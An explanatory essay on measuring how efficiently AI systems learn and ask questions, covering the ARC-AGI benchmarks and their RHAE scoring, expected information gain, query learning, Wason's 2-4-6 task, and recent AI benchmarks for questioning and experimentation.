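Chollet's test came out with the 2019 paper and is now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The rule might be to fill in every closed shape. The puzzles use only what psychologists call core knowledge, such as the idea that objects persist and some basic geometry. Nobody can measure prior knowledge (P), so Chollet designed the puzzles to need very little of it.

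In the first competition, in 2020, the winning program solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles by trying huge numbers of combinations of simple operations. The best entry in 2024 solved 53.5%. By then Chollet had co-founded ARC Prize to run the competitions. In March 2025 it released ARC-AGI-2, whose puzzles take people about five minutes each, compared with 30 seconds for the original set. Scores on both sets are now so high that they leave little room to measure further improvement. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2, which OpenAI released in November 2026, at 98.5% on the first set and 95.8% on the second.

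ARC Prize doubts that all of this progress came from systems that learn better. Its technical paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes how a developer could get a model to invent similar puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the results, millions of times over. The foundation believes that something like this has happened, on purpose or by accident. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta. Those are the correct ARC colours, but the instructions had given only the numbers and never mentioned ARC. Companies have probably raised their scores through this kind of training, which Chollet designed the test to resist.

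ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 turn-based games. Players see a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. They can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell, though most games allow only some of these actions. They aren't told what the keys do or what the aim is. An AI is told that it is playing a game and should win, and it has to discover everything else by trial and error.

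The designers ruled out letters, numbers, pictures of familiar objects such as keys or flowers, and conventions such as green for "go". To check that two games were different enough, they tested whether both could be solved by a single program at most half as long as two separate solutions combined. If so, the games were probably too similar. This test puts program length to practical use, though the same quantity makes Chollet's formula impossible to compute.

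Each game has at least six levels. The first is a tutorial that a player can sometimes win by luck, and later levels combine what the player has learned so far. ARC Prize keeps 110 of the games private. It deliberately made them harder than the 25 public games and gave them different mechanics.

Early models often failed because they misapplied prior knowledge. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that in ARC Prize's study of 160 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, the models kept mistaking new games for old ones, such as *Tetris*, *Frogger* and *Pong*. In a game about combining keys, GPT-5.5 guessed that it was playing *Breakout* and looked for a paddle and a ball. In another game, Opus 4.7 worked out within six moves how to rotate a bucket and how to pour paint, but never worked out that it had to line up the bucket first.

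### How the games are scored

The score is called RHAE (Relative Human Action Efficiency), pronounced "ray". It counts every move a player makes in the game but not reasoning or any other internal step, so an AI can think for an hour between moves without lowering its score.

For each level, ARC Prize takes the number of actions used by the median first-time human player among those who finished it (the slower of the middle two if the number of players is even). With *h* for that number and *a* for the number the AI used, the rules in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* come to this:

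Level score = the smaller of (h / a)² and 1.15

An AI that matches the human action count gets 100% for the level. One that takes twice as many actions gets (1/2)², or 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. An AI that doesn't finish the level gets zero.

The game score is a weighted average of the level scores, in which level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on. It cannot exceed the total weight of the levels the AI finished divided by the total weight of all the levels. In a game with five levels, the weights add up to 15, so an AI that finishes only the first four can score at most 10/15, or 66.7%, however well it plays them. The total RHAE is the unweighted average of the game scores.

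Here is an invented game in which the AI gets stuck on the last level:

| Level | Weight | Human actions | AI actions | Level score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 25% | 0.25 |
| 2 | 2 | 12 | 12 | 100% | 2.00 |
| 3 | 3 | 20 | 10 | 115% | 3.45 |
| 4 | 4 | 30 | 40 | 56% | 2.25 |
| 5 | 5 | 50 | Not finished | 0% | 0 |

The last column adds up to 7.95, which is 53% of 15. On level 3 the AI used half as many actions as the human, so it would have scored 400% without the cap.

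The *ARC-AGI-3* paper is inconsistent about that cap. Its text sets the maximum score for a level at 115%, but its formula limits the ratio to 1.15 and then squares it, which allows 132%. The current scoring page uses 115%. The difference can matter because extra credit on one level offsets a poor result on another. An AI that hit the cap on the first four levels of a five-level game and took twice as many actions as the human baseline on the fifth would score 85% under the current rule and 96.5% under the paper's formula.

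The rules were stricter at launch, when the baseline was the second-best human player and no level could score more than 100%. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives two reasons for the change. In at least one level, an unlucky early choice made the shortest route impossible, so scoring against a very fast baseline rewarded luck. Also, a player who easily beat the baseline on every level but one could still score below 100% overall. The new rules raised human and AI scores by only about half a percentage point.

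### From under 1% to 100%

The best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. Chollet said at the time that any rapid improvement would be real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. Scores rose rapidly within months, with GPT-5.6 Sol reaching 7.8% on 9 July. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% two weeks later and completed five public games that no model had beaten before.

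In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9% in the one that preserves its reasoning. Many reports compared the 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol had used the standard harness, so its score should be compared with Astra's 62.7%. That is still a very large jump in eight weeks.

Newer models have closed most of the remaining gap. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives the standard-harness scores for three of them, and ARC Prize's results page lists the higher scores.

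| Model | Standard harness | With provider's own memory features |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The models' ranking depends on the harness. Claude Fable 5.2 clearly leads in the standard harness but comes third in the other. Scores in the right-hand column are also saturated, so a two-point gap near the top is weak evidence of which model learns faster.

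Before the launch, ARC Prize's staff thought that even an AI that could finish a game would need far more exploration than a person. Instead, ARC Prize found that Astra, at its highest effort setting and in the more favourable harness, used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer actions per level on average. RHAE doesn't capture the size of this advantage, because an AI reaches the maximum score for a level once it uses about 7% fewer actions than the human.

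Astra's notes partly show how it did this. It invented a shorthand for each game, in which a single line could record the turn, the player's coordinates, and that the player was empty-handed and facing west. It also wrote down the rules it had worked out and the moves it planned to make. Keeping such notes looks much more like learning a game than trying moves at random does.

### What the action count leaves out

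RHAE can be criticized for leaving out computation. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses, and estimates that the energy used by a player's brain would cost less than a tenth of a cent. People are still far more efficient if efficiency includes money or energy.

ARC Prize's answer is that other benchmarks already measure cost, and that actions measure something different, which is how much contact with the environment a player needed. It also publishes the cost of each run next to the score. This seems right for measuring learning efficiency. Thinking isn't experience, and in a field like medicine each experiment can cost far more than the thinking behind it. More thinking didn't always cost more overall, either. In the standard harness, Astra's run at maximum effort cost $26,098 and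 its run with no reasoning cost $49,791, presumably because it wasted so many more moves. (The pattern isn't tidy, since Astra did twice as well with no reasoning as it did at low effort.)

A less familiar problem is that RHAE counts exploratory actions together with those needed to complete the level. Suppose a level takes at least 40 actions for someone who already knows what to do. A person who needs 50 has used 10 to find out how the level works. An AI that needs 60 has used 20, so it learned half as efficiently, but RHAE gives it 69%. The longer the shortest solution, the less RHAE reflects differences in learning. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper includes estimates of the shortest solutions, so the foundation could subtract them, though the result would be less reliable on levels where people barely explore.

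Squaring the ratio is also open to challenge, because it can change which system comes first. ARC Prize squared it because it thought 50% was too generous a score for an AI that takes twice as many actions as a person. Suppose one AI finishes every level with twice the human number of actions, while another plays 40% of the levels (by weight) as efficiently as a person and finishes none of the rest. The first wins by 50% to 40% without squaring but loses by 25% to 40% with it. It's hard to say which is the better learner, but their ranking under RHAE depends on the exponent chosen.

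In practice the exponent has probably mattered less than this suggests, and for most of the time RHAE has been in use, it has mainly measured how many levels a model could finish. ARC Prize found that leading models tend either to fail to understand a game or to play it about as efficiently as people do. The official leaderboard also stops a model once it has used five times the human number of actions on a level, so any finished level scores at least 4%. A model with a total score of 0.5% has therefore finished at most an eighth of the levels by weight.

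The forum user momom2 makes a harsher version of this criticism in *momom2's Shortform*, calling RHAE close to a binary measure of whether an AI matches the best humans. The move to a median baseline addresses part of this criticism, but the median includes only people who finished, and in the public games fewer than half of the recorded attempts reached the end.

Prior training is a more serious objection. If a company trained a model on thousands of similar games, the result would count as efficient learning under RHAE, although in Chollet's formula the training would increase P and lower the score. Targeted preparation can have a large effect. Researchers at Duke University built a harness for Claude Opus 4.6 while looking at three of the public games. In ARC Prize's own tests, the harness raised the model's score from 0% to 97.1% on a public game that the researchers hadn't seen, but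 made no difference on another.

ARC Prize replies that it keeps most of the games secret, makes them unlike the public ones, and reports official scores only for general-purpose systems that nobody has specially prepared for the test. The first two precautions are real, but the third depends largely on trust, because ARC Prize reaches these models through the companies' own servers and can't see what they trained on. The results page gives one reason for suspicion about the older puzzles. Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 in November but 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. You'd expect that gap if its developers had trained it on tasks like the older puzzles but not on games, or if games are simply harder for small models. Only the developers could settle the question, by training a second copy without such practice.

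Finally, the games are a narrow sample of what people learn. One studio made them all, and they use the same kind of grid and the same few controls. They are deterministic, so the same action in the same situation always has the same result, and every level has a fixed way to win. Someone learning to be a nurse or run a shop gets unclear feedback from people who change their minds, and has to decide what counts as success.

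ARC Prize accepts this objection. It called Astra's results meaningful progress towards generalisation but declined to call the system AGI, because the games don't represent the complexity and open-endedness of the real world. The foundation defines AGI by learning efficiency, and Astra had just beaten people on its measure of that, but the definition requires a system to learn *any* skill a human can, and the games test only one kind. ARC Prize had also said this at launch, so it didn't change its standard after seeing the results.

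The foundation is working on ARC-AGI-4, which it hopes to launch in early 2027. According to Faisal, it will test whether AI can come up with new ideas instead of applying known ones. The organisers think this year's AI proofs of famous mathematical problems came from the abilities that ARC-AGI-3 tests, applied to questions that people had already made precise. An artificial scientist of the kind Bennett describes would also have to find the question.

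## What makes a question a good one, and can that be scored?

A scientist usually has to choose between experiments before knowing how any of them will turn out. In *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, Lindley (1956) proposed calculating how much uncertainty each experiment should remove on average, and running the one that should remove the most. The same method can score a question by how much uncertainty its answer should remove.

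Uncertainty here means entropy, a quantity from Claude Shannon's theory of communication. If the possibilities have probabilities p, then the entropy in bits is:

H = −Σ p × log₂ p

Sixteen equally likely possibilities have an entropy of 4 bits, and a certain outcome has an entropy of 0. Entropy is also a system's expected log loss when it predicts the outcome, if its probabilities are right.

The expected information gain (EIG) of a question is the entropy now minus the average entropy after the answer:

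EIG = H(now) − Σ P(a) × H(after a), over every possible answer a

In the game of twenty questions, one player thinks of something and the other tries to identify it with yes-or-no questions. Suppose the answer is one of 16 animals, all equally likely.

| Question | Chance of yes | Animals left after yes | Animals left after no | EIG in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it one of these eight? | 1/2 | 8 | 8 | 1 |
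| Is it one of these four? | 1/4 | 4 | 12 | 0.81 |
| Is it the otter? | 1/16 | 1 | 15 | 0.34 |
| Is it an animal? | 1 | 16 | – | 0 |

A yes to the otter question would gain all 4 bits, but the chance of a yes is only 1 in 16. A no gains just 0.09 bits, so the question gains about a third of a bit on average. A player who halves the list with each question always needs four questions, while one who guesses animals one by one needs 8.4 on average. No yes-or-no question has an EIG above one bit, and twenty questions that each gain a full bit can pick out one thing from just over a million.

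### Two systems and one broken cable

Suppose a cable has a break at one of 1,024 positions, all equally likely. A test between two neighbouring positions shows which side of that point the break is on. One system picks test points at random, while another always tests the middle of the stretch where the break could still be.

The two systems make identical predictions from the same data, because both treat every position that the results haven't ruled out as equally likely. If a tester shows them the same results, they will have the same log loss.

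The two systems perform very differently when they choose their own tests. The halving system narrows the break down to 512 positions, then 256, and finds it after ten tests. After ten random tests, about a sixth of the cable, or 171 positions, is still undecided on average. (After n random tests, the average is roughly 2/(n + 2) of the range.) Most random tests soon land on stretches that earlier results have already ruled out, so they add no information. Even if the random system never repeats a test, it needs about 680 tests on average to be sure where the break is.

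Scoring each system's predictions on its own tests would make things worse, because the worse experimenter would get the better score. The halving system can never predict which half the break is in, so it loses one bit in log loss on each result, or 10 bits in total. The random system can often predict its results with certainty, so its total log loss over ten tests is only about 2.9 bits. A system that kept repeating one test would get an almost perfect score.

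This happens because, when answers are never wrong, the EIG of a question equals the log loss that the system expects on the answer. A tester therefore has to score predictions on shared data and score questions separately. One way to score the questions is to give each system's tests and results to the same third learner and measure how uncertain it remains. Here, the third learner would have one position left from the halving system's tests and about 171 from the other's.

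### How much can choosing save?

In active learning, a system chooses which examples to get answers about. Methods are usually compared by how many examples they need to reduce the error rate to some small value, ε. Dasgupta's *Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning* explains that for a single boundary, like the break in the cable, random examples require a number on the order of 1/ε, while halving requires on the order of log(1/ε). An error rate of one in a thousand therefore takes roughly a thousand random examples or ten chosen by halving, and an error rate of one in a million takes roughly a million or twenty.

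Savings on this scale also occur in some problems with many dimensions. *Active and passive learning of linear separators under log-concave distributions* (2012) proves this for data divided by a flat boundary and drawn from a broad family of distributions that includes the bell curve.

Such questions aren't always available. Suppose the cable has a short damaged patch instead of a break, and a test shows only whether one spot is damaged. Until a test hits the patch, each result rules out only a small stretch. If the patch could be anywhere and covers a fraction ε of the cable, Dasgupta shows that finding it takes on the order of 1/ε tests, however cleverly the system chooses them. Once a test has hit the patch, the system can quickly find both ends by halving.

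*Search Improves Label for Active Learning* (2016) removes the difficulty by letting the learner ask for a counterexample to a set of hypotheses. A system could then ask, in effect, "Is the whole cable sound? If not, show me a damaged spot", and start halving the search range immediately.

The computer scientist Dana Angluin had already compared kinds of question systematically. In the set-up of Angluin (1988), in *Queries and Concept Learning*, a learner tries to identify a hidden set and can ask a teacher six kinds of question:

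| Kind | Question |
|---|---|
| Membership | Does this item belong to the hidden set? |
| Equivalence | Is this exactly the hidden set? |
| Subset | Is everything in this set also in the hidden set? |
| Superset | Does this set contain the whole hidden set? |
| Disjointness | Do this set and the hidden set have nothing in common? |
| Exhaustiveness | Do this set and the hidden set cover everything between them? |

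For every kind except membership, the teacher backs up a "no" with a counterexample.

Suppose one of 1,024 boxes contains a coin, and the learner may name only one box at a time. With membership, equivalence, subset and disjointness questions, the search can take 1,023 questions, because each "no" rules out only one box. One superset question is enough. The learner asks, "Does box 7 contain everything you've hidden? If not, show me something that's elsewhere," and the answer reveals where the coin is.

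Counterexamples matter just as much in learning how a simple machine works. Angluin describes a method that uses membership and equivalence questions to identify any finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states, in a reasonable time. *Negative Results for Equivalence Queries* (Angluin, 1990) proves that equivalence questions alone can't do this. If the teacher says only yes or no and gives no counterexamples, a learner using both kinds of question can still need 1,048,575 of them to identify a lock that opens to a single sequence of 20 zeros and ones. In some artificial problems, all six kinds of question, even with counterexamples, are no better than trying the hypotheses one by one.

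The number of questions a system asks is a fair measure of its skill at asking them only if every system is allowed the same kinds of question and gets the same kind of answer. Otherwise, a mediocre learner with a helpful teacher may need fewer questions than an excellent learner that gets only yes-or-no answers.

### Poor predictors choose poor questions

EIG can also be written in terms of predictions about the answer, as Rainforth, Foster and colleagues (2023), in *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design*, show:

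EIG = (entropy of the answer now) − (average entropy of the answer if you knew which hypothesis was true)

The first term is large when the system can't predict the outcome. Subtracting the second removes the uncertainty that would remain however much the system learned. The result of a fair coin toss is very uncertain, but someone who already knows the coin is fair learns nothing about the coin by tossing it, so the formula gives 1 − 1 = 0.

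An object moving in a circle might be held by either gravity or a spring. Both laws predict the same circle, so watching it for longer has an expected information gain (EIG) of zero. Moving the object to twice the distance from the center and letting go has an EIG of one bit if the two laws are equally likely, because each predicts a definite and different pull.

*Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) explains that EIG is the reduction a forecaster should expect in its log loss for whatever it is trying to find out. The first halving test on the cable, for example, cuts the expected log loss for the position of the break from 10 bits to 9.

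The forecaster calculates that expectation from its own beliefs, which may be wrong. Suppose it wrongly assigns a 50% probability to the break being in the first 16 positions. It will test at the end of those 16 and expect to gain one bit. If all 1,024 positions are actually equally likely, that test yields only 0.12 bits on average.

Wrong assumptions can cause more lasting errors. Rainforth and colleagues point out that if a system assumes a straight-line relationship, the tests it calculates to be most informative are always at the two extremes. For example, a system that assumed a straight-line relationship between fertiliser and crop yield would test only the smallest and largest doses. If both gave poor harvests but a medium dose would have given an excellent one, the system would grow more confident with each test that fertiliser makes no difference.

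Good prediction is therefore necessary for choosing good questions by this method, but the two systems with the cable show that it isn't sufficient.

The dependence on beliefs also makes it hard to score somebody else's question. *Asking the right questions about the psychology of human inquiry* (Coenen, Nelson and Gureckis, 2018) discusses a famous experiment with four cards that show A, K, 2 and 7. People choose which cards to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Only the A and the 7 could break the rule, yet many people turn over the 2 and few turn over the 7. In 1994 Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater calculated that the 2 has a higher EIG than the 7 if people assume that vowels and even numbers are rare. People may assume this, but a researcher who is free to choose the assumptions can make many strange questions look sensible. Testers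 of AI can avoid this problem by stating the possibilities and their probabilities at the start.

### Costs, mistakes and goals

EIG ignores differences in what questions cost to answer. If the middle of the cable is under a motorway, three tests elsewhere could cost less than one there. Ginebra (2007), in *On the Measure of the Information in a Statistical Experiment*, sets costs aside and finds no general agreement even on what counts as a valid measure of information. A tester can divide the gain by the cost, but must first decide what each question costs. RHAE in effect counts every move in a game equally.

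Wrong answers are a problem mainly for systems that don't allow for them, because the formula can account for a faulty instrument if its error rate is known. If the device gives a wrong reading one time in ten, a test at the midpoint of the cable gains 0.53 bits instead of 1, so ten tests gain at most 5.3 of the 10 bits needed. A halving system that treats every reading as correct would still stop after ten tests. One wrong reading would permanently send it to the wrong part of the cable, so about 65% of the time it would settle on a wrong location with complete certainty.

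Unreliable answers are also common for the questions that would be most useful. For example, a system would learn the most from borderline scans about where doctors draw the line between healthy and diseased tissue, but doctors are most likely to disagree on those scans.

A system that always picks the question with the highest immediate EIG can miss a good sequence of questions. For example, the aim might be to find out whether two hidden coins show the same side. Looking at the first coin has an EIG of zero, because a match is still as likely as not. Looking at the second then reveals the answer. A system that considered only the next question would prefer an unreliable rumour about whether the coins match to looking at either coin. In science, building a better microscope is often a first step like looking at the first coin.

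The obvious remedy is to plan the whole sequence, but this takes far more computation. Rainforth and colleagues describe methods that do most of this work in advance. These methods train a neural network on simulated experiments to maximise the total gain over all the questions. The network then chooses each real question almost instantly. In published tests, these networks chose better experiments than the usual one-step method did.

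Lindley's measure was for experiments whose object is "not to reach decisions but rather to gain knowledge about the world", but a doctor usually needs to reach a decision. Suppose a patient has one of 16 equally likely diseases, of which 15 need only rest and one is fatal without surgery tonight. A test that splits the 15 mild diseases roughly in half gains about a bit, yet it may not help the doctor decide whether to operate. A test for the fatal disease gains only about a third of a bit and could save the patient's life.

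The formula can handle this if the doctor measures uncertainty about the treatment instead of the disease. Then only the test for the fatal disease removes all the uncertainty. Some active-learning researchers similarly look for information about the predictions they will need rather than about every setting inside the model. But somebody has to decide what is worth knowing, and anyone designing a general test of "asking good questions" would have to decide this for every task it includes.

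### The missing hypothesis

All of these problems have at least partial remedies. A harder problem is that the formula requires a list of hypotheses, and the true hypothesis may not be on it.

The psychologist Peter Wason devised a simple task that shows how this goes wrong. For *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task* (1960), he told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a rule. To discover the rule, they wrote down other sets of three numbers, and Wason told them whether each set followed it. They were to announce the rule only when they felt highly confident. In Angluin's terms, each set was a membership question, and each announcement was an equivalence question answered without a counterexample.

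The rule was "three numbers in increasing order". Only six of the 29 students got it right on their first guess at the rule, and most of the others proposed something narrower, such as numbers that go up by two. Students whose first guess was wrong had tried fewer than four sets on average, nearly all of which fitted their idea. The six successful students had tried eight, more of which conflicted with their ideas than fitted them. In the end 21 students found the rule, according to *Failing to Falsify* (2026), which gives a version of the task to language models. *FALSIFYBENCH* (2026) tested 12 language models on related games, and none came close to the best possible play.

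Being told they were wrong didn't always help the students. One announced that the middle number was the average of the other two. After hearing that this was incorrect, the student tried 6-10-14, 7-11-15 and 2-25-48, then announced the same rule in different words, saying that the third number is the second plus the difference between the first two.

Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, show that whether confirming tests can expose a wrong guess depends on how the guess relates to the true rule. People often cite Wason's experiment as proof that we should try to refute our ideas instead of confirming them, but he had chosen a rule, "any increasing numbers", for which confirming tests were bound to fail. If you guess "goes up by two", every set that fits your guess, such as 6-8-10 or 20-22-24, also fits his rule, so you never hear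 "no". But if the rule were "consecutive even numbers", your guess would be too broad, and only a set that fits it, such as 1-3-5, could expose the mistake.

In a later version of the task, the experimenters called increasing sets "DAX" and all others "MED", and asked people to work out both rules. People did much better, although they ran even fewer tests that went against their guesses. They looked for examples of MED as well as DAX, so they tried the sets that people in Wason's version had ignored.

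EIG explains part of this. If a student thinks "goes up by two" and "any increasing numbers" are equally likely, then 6-8-10 has an EIG of zero, because both rules allow it, while 1-2-3 has an EIG of one bit. The right question scores higher, but only because the right rule is one of the two the student is considering.

Now suppose the student has thought only of "goes up by two" and "consecutive even numbers". By the student's reckoning, asking about the set 1-3-5 has an EIG of one bit, the highest possible for a yes-or-no question. The answer is yes, which rules out "consecutive even numbers" and leaves the student certain that the rule is "goes up by two", even though that is wrong.

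An obvious fix is to add "something else" to the list. But the formula requires the probability of each answer if "something else" were true, which nobody knows. Suppose the student gives "goes up by two" a probability of 90% and "something else" 10%, and assumes that an unknown rule would allow any given set half the time. Then 6-8-10 and 1-2-3 both have an EIG of 0.19 bits. The student now has a reason to keep testing, but still can't tell from these scores which test is the useful one.

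Listing every possible hypothesis works only for small problems. Coenen and colleagues give the example of working out which variables cause which others. With two variables there are 3 possible patterns of cause and effect, with four there are 543, and with five there are 29,281. They also point out that people often ask useful questions with no hypotheses in mind. A visitor who asks a friend "Where's a good place to eat?" doesn't need to start with a list of restaurants, and may hear about one that wouldn't have been on it.

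Many of the best scientific questions have led to a new hypothesis rather than a choice between existing ones. Before Joseph Black distinguished heat from temperature, anyone who thought the two were the same would have been sure that a thermometer in melting ice would rise steadily. They had no other hypothesis to consider, so the experiment that revealed the difference had an expected information gain (EIG) of zero.

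Prediction scores are useful here because log loss is very high when an answer was very unlikely under every hypothesis on a system's list. The system can treat that as a sign that something is missing from the list. It still has to generate the missing hypothesis, and neither log loss nor EIG measures how well it does so.

A tester can measure this indirectly, as Wason did, by hiding a rule that people or systems are unlikely to think of at first and counting the questions they need to find it. This works only when the tester already knows the answer. When nobody does, the tester can judge a new hypothesis only by whether it leads to better predictions later, which can take years and is too slow for comparing two systems within a week.

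## How well do AI systems ask questions and run experiments?

Most AI tests give the system a question and score its answer. A smaller group of tests require the system to gather the information it needs, either by questioning a partner or by experimenting on something unfamiliar. Test designers can score the questions, the system's resulting understanding, or only its final success. These scores can differ because a system may ask excellent questions but fail to use the answers, or guess correctly without having asked anything useful.

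### Questions about hidden ships

In the board game Battleship, players try to hit ships hidden on a grid. Rothe, Lake and Gureckis used it to study how people ask questions. Participants saw a partly uncovered board and could ask any question about the rest. *Loose LIPS Sink Ships* (2024), which uses the same task, scores each question by its expected information gain (EIG). "What is the top-left corner of the red ship?" has many possible answers, so it can provide far more information than a yes-or-no question.

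The original task tested only how well players asked questions. Each board was a snapshot of a game, so players never had to use the answers, and they could in principle ask for the coordinates of every ship. In *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?*, Grand, Pepe and colleagues (2025) turned the task into a full two-player game and allowed only yes-or-no answers. A captain can ask up to 15 questions and fire up to 40 shots at an 8-by-8 board, and a partner who sees the whole board answers the questions.

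Forty-two people played 126 games. Three language models then played as captain on the same boards, while GPT-5 answered their questions. On a scale from 0 to 1 that rewards hitting ships and penalises wasted shots, Llama 4 Scout scored 0.37, GPT-4o 0.45 and GPT-5 0.72. GPT-5 did about as well as the average person or better. The captain could already have worked out the answers to about 15% of GPT-4o's questions and 19% of Llama's, but people and GPT-5 rarely asked such questions. People and GPT-5 asked about eight questions a game, while the weaker models used nearly all of the 15 allowed.

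Grand and colleagues then had the weaker models propose up to ten questions at a time and used software to pick the one with the highest EIG across a sample of possible boards. The questions got much better, but the models' scores rose by less than 0.03 because they still shot badly. When software also chose the shots and decided when to stop asking, Llama's score reached 0.76. It beat people in 82% of comparisons and cost about 1% as much to run as GPT-5. A tester who scored only the questions would have missed that Llama's biggest handicap was turning answers into decisions.

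This method works because a computer can easily generate possible arrangements of ships, which it can't do for the possibilities in most real problems.

### The missing fact

People who ask for help often leave something out. For example, if Janet had some eggs and ate one, nobody can say how many she has now without knowing how many she started with. *QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) contains thousands of problems that lack at most one fact, and models must pick the right question to ask from a list.

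The best models got over 90% on school mathematics but just under 50% on logic problems and on planning how to stack blocks. Li and colleagues compared them with a simple search program, which got 99.8% in logic and 93.9% in planning when it searched ten steps deep. GPT-4o could solve at least one completed version of every logic problem, though guessing helped because the answers were true or false. It chose the right question for only 27% of the problems. These models all date from 2024 or early 2025.

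In August 2026, *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to problems with up to four missing facts. Its benchmark, MT-InfoSeek, contains 5,251 problems in mathematics, logic, biology, medicine and general knowledge. The models tested on it include GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash.

On the logic problems, the models almost always noticed that something was missing but tended to underestimate how much. When two facts were missing, they guessed too low a number more than four times as often as too high a number. No model identified exactly the right facts more than 40% of the time when two were missing, or more than 20% of the time when three were. Models also tended to stop asking too soon. Continuing to ask mattered more than starting with the best question, because a poor first question did little harm if the second was good.

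MT-InfoSeek's main score measures whether a model has gathered enough facts to settle the answer, regardless of the final answer it gives. Final-answer accuracy can overstate how well a model asks questions. On an earlier medical benchmark, a fairly small model was right in 60–70% of cases before it had asked anything. Accuracy can also understate this skill when a model asks good questions but misuses the replies, as Llama did at Battleship. When several models read the same finished game of twenty questions, the stronger ones named the object more reliably.

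Huang and colleagues also checked expected information gain (EIG) against human judgement in the game of twenty questions. People who saw pairs of questions, without knowing the scores, preferred the one with the higher EIG 76.5% of the time. This is decent evidence that EIG measures what people mean by a good question, at least in a game with a fixed list of answers.

### Experiments on an unknown system

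*BoxingGym* (Gandhi, Li and colleagues, 2025) contains ten simulated scientific settings. For example, the experimenter measures signals at different places to find out where they come from, or records the lengths of dugongs of different ages to work out how they grow. Six language models ran up to ten experiments in each setting. The paper does not compare them with humans.

Gandhi and colleagues scored three things separately: how informative each experiment was compared with the best of 100 random ones, how well the model predicted new results, and how well it explained its findings. To score the explanations, they had a second model, which had seen none of the experiments, make predictions from the explanation alone.

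GPT-4o chose the most informative experiments. One Qwen model chose less informative ones but still made good predictions in some of the sciences. Models often did better when they weren't told what they were studying. Some that were told assumed too much, for instance that a signal faded symmetrically around the centre of the map, and didn't revise the assumption when the results didn't fit it.

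Three scores are better than one, but BoxingGym's score for experiments measures only how much an experiment narrows down the numbers in the correct formula. It gives no extra credit for revealing which formula is correct, although that might be the experiment a scientist needs most. *Model Discovery Agent* (2026), which tests a newer method on BoxingGym, leaves out two of the ten sciences. In those two, a language model plays the human participants, so the experimenter mostly learns about that model's preferences.

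In *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*, Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) present WorldTest, a procedure that scores what a player has learned about a world but not its experiments. The player first explores a small grid world for as long as it likes, with no goal and a button that resets everything. It then takes a test based on that world, which may require it to fill in a hidden part of a picture, notice when a rule changes, or reach a target arrangement. AutumnBench, their first set of such tests, has 43 worlds and 129 tasks.

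Five models from 2025, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, attempted the same tasks as 517 people, and the people scored higher on every kind of task. The comparison favors people, though, because the human score for each task is the 80th percentile of 20 attempts, while each model had one attempt. On a pass-or-fail task, humans get full marks even if only about five of the 20 attempts succeed.

How people explored is more informative than their lead over the models. They often reset the world and then repeated much of what they had just done, which is a good way to find out what difference changing one step makes. Resets made up about 12.5% of people's actions, while resets and waiting together made up less than 7% of every model's. Claude 4 Sonnet never reset in 31 of the 43 worlds. Warrier and colleagues note that they haven't shown that resetting caused people's better scores. A score for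 learned knowledge can't show this either, because poor experiments and poor reasoning about good experiments both lower it.

AutumnBench follows criteria for new games that Ying and colleagues proposed in 2025. The games should have an unfamiliar structure, make sense to people, and vary in how their worlds work and how players can learn about them. In February 2026, Ying and colleagues released AI GameStore, a test adapted from a hundred games made for people. In *DiG-bench* (2026), Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues object that many such games explain most of their rules and require vision, navigation and long-term planning. A low final score therefore doesn't show which ability was missing.

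It is hard to test whether models can discover laws of physics, because their training data already includes the textbook ones. NewtonBench, from October 2025, has 324 tasks in 12 areas of physics. According to Battleday and colleagues, it alters familiar laws so that remembering them doesn't help. For example, gravity might weaken with a different power of the distance. Scoring the final law tests a system's understanding but not how efficiently it experiments, since it could reach the right law after many wasteful experiments.

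*DiscoverPhysics* (2026) criticises recent physics benchmarks for keeping the form of well-known laws and revealing which quantities matter. In its own worlds, an agent places particles, watches them move and must work out a force law that isn't in any textbook. *ExplorationBench* (2026) uses rules that contradict what models have learned. It measures progress at several milestones and sets new tasks after exploration ends, so testers can see how quickly useful knowledge builds up.

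### Seventy games with no instructions

Battleday and colleagues' benchmark, DiG-bench, consists of 70 text games in which players have to discover both the rules and the aim. In one game, lilies grow only on the graves of roses. In another, knaves tell the truth when knights outnumber them. Many have a separate mode where players can experiment without using up their limited moves.

Between May and August 2026, the researchers tested eight models on all 70 games. Claude Opus 5 won 50 and the weakest model won one. At least one person beat each game on a first attempt, so the games are fair, but a typical person might not win them all.

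DiG-bench scores only wins, so careful experimentation and luck can earn the same score. But Battleday and colleagues ran a second experiment that measures quite directly the gap between finding the rules and using them. Gemini 3.1 Pro won 18 games when it had to find out the rules and 69 when it was given them in writing, so once it knew the rules, it could do nearly everything else the games required.

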